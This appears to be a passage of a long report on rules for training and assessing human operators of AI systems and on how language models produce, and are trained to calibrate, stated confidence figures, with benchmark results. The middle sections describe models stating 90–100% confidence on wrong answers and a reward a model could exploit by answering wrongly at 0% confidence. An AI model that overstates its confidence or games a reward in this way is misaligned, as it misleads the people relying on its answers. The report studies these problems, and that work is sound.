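The United States has a rule that mentions assessing operators, but it binds only the federal government. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) orders agencies to provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators of AI". The memorandum, known as M-25-21, comes from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out White House policy. "Operators" evidently means people in the claims handler's position, because the training is meant to help them interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should also be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it.

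The requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A clerk who relies on a model to decide whether someone keeps a federal benefit would normally fall under it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had implemented this and the memorandum's other minimum practices. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

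The minimum practices don't apply to the intelligence agencies, and none of the memorandum applies to AI that is part of a national security system. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement in writing, on the grounds that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

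M-25-21 calls for an "assessment," which is closer to a competency test than anything in the AI Act. But Vought didn't specify what the assessment should cover, and he let each agency decide how often to repeat the training. An agency might meet the requirement by giving its clerks a performance test like the one suggested for the claims desk, or just a short quiz on its AI policy.

M-25-21 also covers model updates. Its definition of a "significant modification" includes changes that make earlier "evaluations, training, or documentation misleading" to users and overseers, as happens to the claims handler's log when the supplier changes the model. Agencies must set out how they will reassess the AI's impact after such a change, but the paragraph on operators doesn't require agencies to retrain or retest them.

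### A voluntary framework with more detail

The fullest description of operator proficiency is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework is voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Under MAP 3.4, organisations define, assess and document their processes for making operators proficient "with AI system performance and trustworthiness".

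NIST's suggested actions are on the *Map* page of the companion playbook. Organisations should identify the skills that operators need and write training materials on the system's known limitations. They should develop procedures to certify people for operating a system "within defined contexts of use", and include information about what lies outside its operational boundaries. They should also involve operators in testing under realistic conditions and track how operators and the system perform together. These measures are similar to a pilot's type rating, but there is no equivalent of the authority that can withhold one.

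NIST seems undecided about what operators should know. Using physicians as an example, it suggests that the challenge is making use of their medical expertise, "not educating the end user about AI system capabilities". This is right about data science, which a doctor can do without, but less convincing about error rates. The claims handler's knowledge of insurance lets her judge an answer once she has opened the policy, but she needs to know how often the model is wrong before she can decide whether to open it.

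In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, which applies the framework to systems such as language models. Under MAP 3.4, NIST asks organisations to keep tests of human proficiency separate from tests of the model's capabilities. To see why, suppose the claims desk scored its staff by the share of their final decisions that were right. An operator who accepted every answer would score 70.5% with the present model. If the supplier then released a version that was right 95% of the time, her score would rise to 95% although she had learned nothing. A separate test of the operator would count how many wrong answers she accepts and how many right ones she rejects.

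NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those subjects have little to do with operator proficiency, so MAP 3.4 may well remain, but an office that bases a test on it should check the new version.

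### Weapons and aircraft

The US military has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The Department of Defense updated it in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Under the directive, the armed services should also train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

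This is a sensible aim that would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003. But appropriate care is a standard of conduct, and a crew can act carefully on what it has learned without knowing how often the software misclassifies aircraft.

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the deadline fell in early September. A yearly review would help the policy keep up with the technology, but it would not by itself update any operator's knowledge.

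The Pentagon's rule for software development depends much less on an operator's judgement of the model. The instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, treats all AI-generated code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must review and test it at least roughly as rigorously as code written by hand, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Developers must also record which models and versions they used. They don't have to decide how far to trust a model's stated 95% confidence, because the code goes through review either way. The claims desk could adopt the same rule, but would then save little time by using the model. The rule also assumes that reviewers are good at finding errors.

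Civil aviation has the strictest licensing of people but, so far, only drafts on how they should work with AI. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which is not binding. EASA (2026) then invited comments until 12 August on a new issue of its concept paper, which is technical guidance. Earlier issues covered AI that assists people or cooperates with them. The new one adds "advanced automation", where the human end user may be elsewhere or not present at all. If no end user is present, any competency test would have to apply to whoever decided that the system could run alone.

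### Whether anyone has to know the error rate

None of these instruments requires an operator to show that she knows the model's measured error rate.

| Instrument | Who must act | Status | What it asks for | Proof of operator performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI | New wording in force since 27 July 2026 | Support for AI literacy | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Accuracy figures; a design that people can oversee | No |
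| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates | Competence, training, authority, support | No test named |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Deadline was 3 April 2026 | Periodic training and assessment on the specific system | Some assessment, content left open |
| NIST MAP 3.4 and AI 600-1 | Organisations that choose to | Framework under revision | Proficiency standards, certification procedures | Suggested |
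| Directive 3000.09 | US military | 2023 version; update ordered in June 2026 | Training, appropriate care | None tied to error rates |
| EASA proposals | Aviation | Drafts issued for comment | Guidance on trustworthy AI | None in force |

For the claims handler to show such knowledge, someone would have to measure the error rate on her kind of work, tell her the result and check that she uses it. The AI Act relies on the provider's figure for this measurement, which may not fit her work. M-25-21 handles measurement better because it requires agencies to test a high-impact system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model itself can send it questions and observe the answers, much as the claims desk did with its 200. Agencies must then keep monitoring the system.

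A federal agency that follows M-25-21 should therefore already have something like an error rate for its own use of the model, and it must assess its operators. It could use the error rate in those assessments for very little money. But nothing requires it to, and the people who test the model may work in a different department from those who train the operators.

Even if a rule did require operators to know the number, an operator could comply by reciting it and still accept every answer because the queue is long.

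### Whether people can do what the rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that relied on human oversight and argued that people are generally unable to perform the functions these policies give them. They can't reliably tell good advice from bad, and they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because a person is nominally in charge, and by shifting the blame for failures onto that person.

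Article 14 is open to the objection that listing what overseers must be able to do doesn't make them able to do it. Experiments are needed to show whether warning people about automation bias changes their behaviour, and the Act's duties would apply even if it didn't.

One reply is that a rule can make the duty depend on tested performance instead of assuming the ability. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has no legal force but recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs in a test environment. In one example, a doctor has to approve insulin doses proposed by an AI system. During the test, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must notice it, mark it as wrong and give the correct dose. The deployer analyses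 the responses to judge how well its staff can oversee the system.

AESIA also recommends that training include an evaluation, especially when there is a new version of the data or the model, which is effectively requalification. The guide includes no pass mark, and its examples count only the errors that people catch. A doctor who rejected every dose would catch every error, so the deployer would also have to count the correct doses that the doctor rejected. A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, might eventually settle such details, but it was still in development when the agency published its guide in December 2025.

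The reply is largely a concession to Green, who proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and produce evidence that people can oversee it as intended. A forced-error test is one way to get that evidence. Green and the defenders of oversight rules disagree mainly about what the results would be. They would probably vary by job, since checking a household policy with fifteen minutes to spare is far easier than judging a radar track in ten seconds.

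A test only answers the objection if failing it has consequences. Article 26 is vaguely worded but may be stricter than it looks. It requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. On a strict reading, a deployer that tested its staff and found nobody competent could not lawfully use the system. That reading also gives a cautious company a reason not to test its staff.

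Green's point about blame is harder to answer. A failed test protects the operator because the employer learns of the problem before anyone is harmed, but the employer can use a passed test to blame the operator. If the claims handler has a certificate and later misses an error that most of her colleagues would also have missed, the company can cite the certificate as evidence that she was competent to catch it.

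## How a language model produces a statement of confidence

The claims handler's model gave its answer about the burst pipe a confidence of 95%. A different method could have given her a different figure for the same answer, because researchers have at least four ways to get a confidence figure from a language model, and they measure different things.

### Four ways to get a figure

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and then picks one. Anyone who can see these probabilities can use them as a confidence. Suppose the claims handler asks for a one-word answer, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.88, "No" 0.11 and everything else 0.01. Its confidence in "Yes" is then 88%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

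Longer answers are harder to score this way because the same meaning can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. Written reasoning is also a problem because the model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the probability of those last words is high whatever the quality of the reasoning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens in a reasoning model and got an ECE of 0.36, which is very poor. The AUROC was 0.72, so the averages still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well.

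An operator can see the probabilities only if the supplier releases them, and most deployed models don't expose them, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o is one exception. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) obtained its probabilities through OpenAI's programming interface for *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. An ordinary chat window doesn't show them.

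Another method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of the word "True". For the burst pipe, this might be 0.74. This probability applies to the whole answer, so it depends less on the answer's wording. But this method also needs token probabilities. In a chat window, the claims handler would see only the word "True", whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

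An operator needs no special access to measure how often a model's answers agree. She asks the same question ten times in separate conversations, and if seven answers are "Yes" and three are "No", the confidence in "Yes" is 70%. This measures how stable the answer is, but it takes ten times as many queries. With longer answers, she or a program must also decide which ones mean the same thing. This method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

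Or she can ask for a number, as she did, and get 95% from a single query.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs | Burst pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favours these words | Probabilities from the supplier | 88% |
| True-or-false check | How strongly it favours "True" when shown the answer | The same, and a second query | 74% |
| Agreement | How often the answer recurs | Several queries | 70% |
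| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked | One query | 95% |

None of these signals is the model's real confidence, and an operator can judge them only by how well they have predicted correct answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several signals on the same 1,000 trivia questions, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. In that test, stated confidence was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with 97.7% of the figures at or near the maximum and an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how widely the model had spread its probability over possible first tokens did better, with an AUROC of 0.701.

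Cacioli also reports 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but that figure comes from counting how many of the ten answers were correct. An operator can't reproduce it without the answer key, so the claims handler can only count how many answers agree with each other.

In practice, she can use the model's stated confidence for every claim, but can check agreement across ten queries only for the few claims that justify it. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement sorted answers better than stated confidence did, which is a reason to use it for large payments, although their models were small.

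### What happens inside the model

A model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each token each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. With an open model, researchers can read and change these numbers. They can fit a "probe", a simple formula that predicts something from the activations, such as whether the answer is right. They can also "steer" the model by adding a chosen pattern to the activations, then observe how the output changes.

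Kumaran and colleagues used these tools to find out when a stated confidence forms. The model might work it out only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or it might form an assessment while answering and store it. Most of the tests used Gemma 3 27B, a model from the researchers' employer, Google DeepMind. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then instructions for rating confidence that ended in a colon. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the instructions after it. If those activations already encode a confidence, it formed before the model processed the request for a rating.

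Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the very next token had no effect. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information moves there in later layers. The researchers then took the line-break activations from a low-confidence question and put them into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Activations from another high-confidence question had much less effect.

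They also cut the final colon's connection to the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the line break changed about 21% of ratings in a shortened prompt but made no difference in the full one, possibly because the information can travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. They therefore call stored confidence the dominant route in the settings they tested, and acknowledge that there are others. Several of the tests gave similar results in a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

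The stored assessment also contains information beyond the token probabilities. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the token probabilities explained only 10%. But the stated rating was no better than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why a model that holds useful information about its accuracy would state a poor confidence figure. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models answer each question 50 times, measured the share of correct answers, and fitted a probe to predict that share from activations recorded before the answer began. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the predicted share correlated with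 the true share at 0.80. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate a question without solving it.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Between the two probes' directions, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space this large would also be nearly at right angles, so the result means that the model's stated confidence has almost no built-in link to its accuracy signal. The two signals might still overlap in other directions, so Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for each signal. The two sets were about as far apart as random sets.

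The similarity between the two directions also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar also computed the directions by subtracting average activations for low values from those for high values. With this method, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. They suggest that the activity of working hard on a problem gets mistaken for a sign of confidence, but they didn't test this directly.

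They then steered the model's stated confidence to match the probe's prediction, using a separate steering strength for each question. On mathematics problems this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the improvement comes from the probe, since the steering makes the model state roughly what the probe predicts. The method also requires access to the activations, a set of questions with known answers, and many runs per question, so it is suited to developers rather than claims staff.

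These findings are compatible with those from Gemma 3 27B. Miao and Ungar studied forecasts that small models made before answering, whereas Kumaran and colleagues studied a larger model's ratings of finished answers. A model may be better at judging an answer it has already written than at predicting whether it will write a good one. Neither team tested a leading commercial system, and Miao and Ungar say it is unknown whether their result holds for larger models.

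Confidence also affects whether models answer. In the other study, Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 four-choice questions, then asked them again with the option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, and its token probabilities from the first round predicted which questions it would decline much better than question difficulty did. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict refusals even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5% of questions when they steered it towards low confidence and 7.0% when they steered it towards high confidence.

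GPT-4o did not use the information in its token probabilities very well, though. Its accuracy was 63.7% on the full set of questions and 69.1% on those it chose to answer. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so dropping the 56.6% of questions with the lowest probabilities should have raised accuracy much more.

### How training shifts the figure

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Training penalizes its predictions using the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this penalty pushes token probabilities towards calibration. If a model gave too much probability to the statements it rates as likely, training could still easily reduce the penalty by scaling all those probabilities down.

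OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contains a well-known chart, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. It plots the probability the model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions against how often those options were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the match was visibly worse after post-training, the later stage in which developers use human feedback and other rewards to turn the model into an assistant. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes this as a trade-off in which post-training reduces the rate of invented facts but also reduces calibration somewhat.

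Those plots show token probabilities, so they don't measure how well calibrated a model's stated confidence is. Pretraining never compares a written "95%" with how often the model itself is right. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. So post-training can make token probabilities less reliable and leave stated confidence as the better guide. Stated confidence is still flawed after post-training, however. Miao and Ungar note that models tuned to follow instructions are more overconfident than their pretrained versions. The steering patterns they took from the pretrained models still changed the confidence that the tuned models stated, which suggests that tuning had not erased the underlying direction.

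Grading is one likely cause of overconfidence. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit for "I don't know".

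They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would fit a threshold of two thirds.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is −0.6, so it should decline.

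Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't train a model to test the argument. They also assume that developers train towards the benchmarks on which others will rank them, which is plausible but hard to verify from outside. Meeting a threshold is also less demanding than stating a confidence, because the model only needs to judge whether its answer is more than 75% likely to be correct, and could treat 76% and 99% alike.

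### Rewards that make truthful confidence pay

Damani and colleagues trained a model to write both an answer and a confidence, and rewarded it for both. With y again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The second part is the Brier penalty for a single answer. To see which q pays best, suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The reward is then 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, and the average works out as

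Expected R = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model controls q, and the last term is zero only when q equals p, so overstating or understating its confidence lowers the reward. If it reports truthfully, the reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The y at the front is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. With y included, that strategy earns zero, which is never more than p². Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score would not give the same protection, because its penalties have no limit. A model that had an even chance of being right and truthfully stated 50% would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0%, which would earn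 zero.

In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Training on right-or-wrong rewards gave 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which means the stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term gave 62.1% accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Telling the model trained without the Brier term to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

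The gains were smaller on six other sets of questions, where the ECE was 0.21. That was still much better than the 0.46 for right-or-wrong training, but an operator whose work differs from the training questions shouldn't expect an ECE of 0.03.

The derivation shows which stated confidence would earn the highest reward, but a model may not reach it in training, because it learns only from the outputs it produces. In their work on reasoning models, Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three models before any confidence training, and fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior. When they trained one of the models using the reward with the Brier term, its ECE improved but its AUROC did not. The few figures it gave most often had moved closer to its average accuracy, but they separated right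 answers from wrong ones no better than before.

Training pushes the model towards or away from a confidence figure in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model writes "95%" in 99 cases out of 100, all other figures share the remaining 1%, so it hardly ever produces a well-judged "40%" that training could reward.

Their remedy is an extra stage of training beforehand, on examples that cover the whole range. They have the model answer each question 50 times and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.4, so right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, and the average target is still 0.4. The model learns the confidence figures from all the answers but the reasoning only from correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to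 imitate its errors. This improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reward methods they tried.

Cacioli ran into the same problem by accident. He had preregistered a plan to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. To avoid training on errors, he left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, which removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he put those questions back, it rose to 0.774 on new questions. He presents this second result as exploratory. Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, and the model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time. An operator could therefore use the labels to sort answers, but not to estimate how likely an answer is to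 be right.

### What developers ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. It asks the model to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty where it matters, and ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

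Right-or-wrong grading gives the last three outcomes the same zero, so a company that trained on such grades would work against its own ranking. The reward with the Brier term fits the ranking much better. But the documents state aims, and neither gives a figure, such as a maximum ECE, that an operator could hold the company to. The claims handler can't infer from them that the model's answers about household policies are right 95% of the time when it states 95% confidence.

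### Whether stated confidence is only text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that when someone asks a language model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". They think the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they do, so calibration has to come from outside. All three are affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and the paper argues for a rival type of model and describes one instance of it. The claim may still be right, but this is a reason to check it.

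Some of the evidence fits the view that a model picks up the language of confidence separately from any signal of its accuracy. The stated confidence figures were at or near chance in Gemma 3 4B before training and in the Qwen model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. One would also expect such a model to have the nearly perpendicular directions that Miao and Ungar found.

But stated confidence seems to be more than a habit of speech. Moving activations from one question to another also moved a level of confidence. Stated confidence also helped to predict which questions a model would decline, even once token probabilities were known. As a control, Cacioli trained a second copy of the model on the same confidence figures, shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, against 0.774 for the copy trained on the true figures. Both copies had the same amount of practice at writing percentages,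 so the improvement must have come from information about the questions.

A stated confidence figure can carry information about whether an answer is correct even though it is generated text, just as the generated answer about the burst pipe can carry information about the policy. How much it carries depends on the model and its training. In the studies above, the AUROC ranged from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to about 0.77.

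Vandeventer and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that calibration comes from outside the model. Damani and colleagues needed answer keys to compute their rewards, and the claims desk had to check 200 answers to find out that those given with 95% confidence were right 80% of the time. But the same is true of weather forecasters and any statistical model, since nobody can tell how often forecasts come true without looking at outcomes.

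## How well stated confidence matches the correctness of answers

Researchers test stated confidence much as the claims desk did, but on questions whose answers they already know. Results for recent models range from good calibration to higher confidence on wrong answers than on right ones.

### The newest models

The best recent figures come from text annotation, in which a model assigns labels to passages of text. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared 19 language models with Jev, a specialised model that computes a probability for each label. Jev's median ECE across the tasks was 0.157. Sixteen of the language models did worse. The other three, all Claude models, did better using only a written confidence number: Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Sonnet 5 (0.075). The confidence interval for Opus 5 runs from 0.046 to 0.137,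 which is too wide to rank the three. An ECE of 0.07 is about half that of the claims log.

Models' stated confidence matches their accuracy less well when they work as agents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on agentic question answering and found that they routinely stated 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Fable 5's figures varied more. Sol's figures would therefore give the claims handler little help in choosing which answers to check.

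In a narrower test, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge authors' ages from their writing, and included an item designed so that the style pointed to the wrong author. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. It was higher on wrong answers for the Gemini and Grok models and GPT-4o, so an operator who checked those models' low-confidence answers first would have started with the ones more likely to be right. The misleading style plausibly produced both the wrong answer and the high confidence. One task can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but an insurance policy with a familiar layout and one unusual exclusion could mislead a model in the same way.

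### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested more models under the same conditions. ConfidenceBench has 50 questions of each of four kinds. The spatial questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom that someone turns upside down onto a table. The mathematics questions take several steps, and a single rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option. Word-lookup questions ask for an exact word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The "unknowable" questions concern things like the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

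One researcher wrote all 200 questions without help from a language model, and the team has kept them private so that they don't end up in training data. Each of the 15 models answered the whole set three times. The table gives ten of the 16 results, including the one from the human volunteer. The last column, calculated from the accuracy, is the Brier score a model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

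| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
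| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last five models all scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The constant report is a fairer comparison, because a guesser's errors are easy to predict. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it, so their confidence figures were somewhat useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly equalled it, and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Only Flash-Lite did much worse, and an operator would have been better off ignoring its figures.

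The constant report also separates the two leaders. Opus 4.6 improved on it by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.040.

The volunteer improved on it by 0.103, more than any model. But this was one person, with internet access and exactly one minute per question. The volunteer's published accuracy on the four kinds of question was 88%, 92%, 56% and 28%, which averages 66%, not the 70.5% reported overall. ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline. The Brier scores support "match" but not clearly "exceed", because the two leading models were ahead by only 0.002, less than their own scores varied between runs.

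Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. On the unknowable questions, the better models stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess, so they may have just repeated the number. An operator would waste some time checking answers that were more reliable than their stated confidence suggested, but this is usually less harmful than trusting unreliable ones. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

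Flash-Lite stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for almost every answer, and its accuracy hardly rose with its stated confidence. The Gemini 2.5 models all did better, although they are older. An office that switched to Flash-Lite because it was cheaper and more recent would have got worse confidence figures without any warning. Larger model size and more reasoning effort seem to help, though not consistently. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low reasoning setting, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high (lower is better), while the much smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 0.131.

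ConfidenceBench includes no model from the second half of 2026, so an operator can't use it to judge whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 is better calibrated than the models it does include.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The same models look far worse on harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam of 2,500 academic questions contributed by experts, each with a clear answer that a quick internet search won't find. Scale, the company that built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error on its leaderboard (Scale Labs, *Humanity's Last Exam*). This is calculated by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The claims log would score √0.0195 = 0.14, or 14 on the leaderboard, which uses percentages.

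These are Scale's figures for some well-known models, several of which Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* also lists.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 21.6% | 72 |

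Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, has an accuracy of 46.1% in the same table but no calibration figure.

A model that was right 46.4% of the time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was, would get an error of 51 by stating about 97% confidence in every answer. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives about 94%. The 25-point rise in accuracy could therefore explain why the error of Google's models fell from 72 to 51, even if the models became no more cautious. The small models described earlier followed the same pattern, with accuracy rising towards a fixed level of confidence. Another model in Scale Labs' table was right 46.5% of the time but had an error of only 20, so such high errors aren't inevitable on hard questions.

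The way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates overconfidence, because they considered a short-answer question only if several leading models had got it wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model stated 70% confidence on 1,000 questions and got 300 wrong, its confidence on an exam made up of those 300 would be 70% and its accuracy would be 0%. Later models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably share some of the earlier models' mistakes, so the effect may be weaker for them but still present.

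Some of the answer key is also wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect, according to Wikipedia. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions and tested models on both versions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49, which is still very large. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 to 45. Similarly, if a colleague at the claims desk marked correct answers as wrong, the model would seem more overconfident than it was.

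### Whether models decline when they do not know

A model can also show uncertainty by not answering. AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero.

This scoring matches the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence threshold of 50%. An insurer would want a much higher threshold before promising a customer money.

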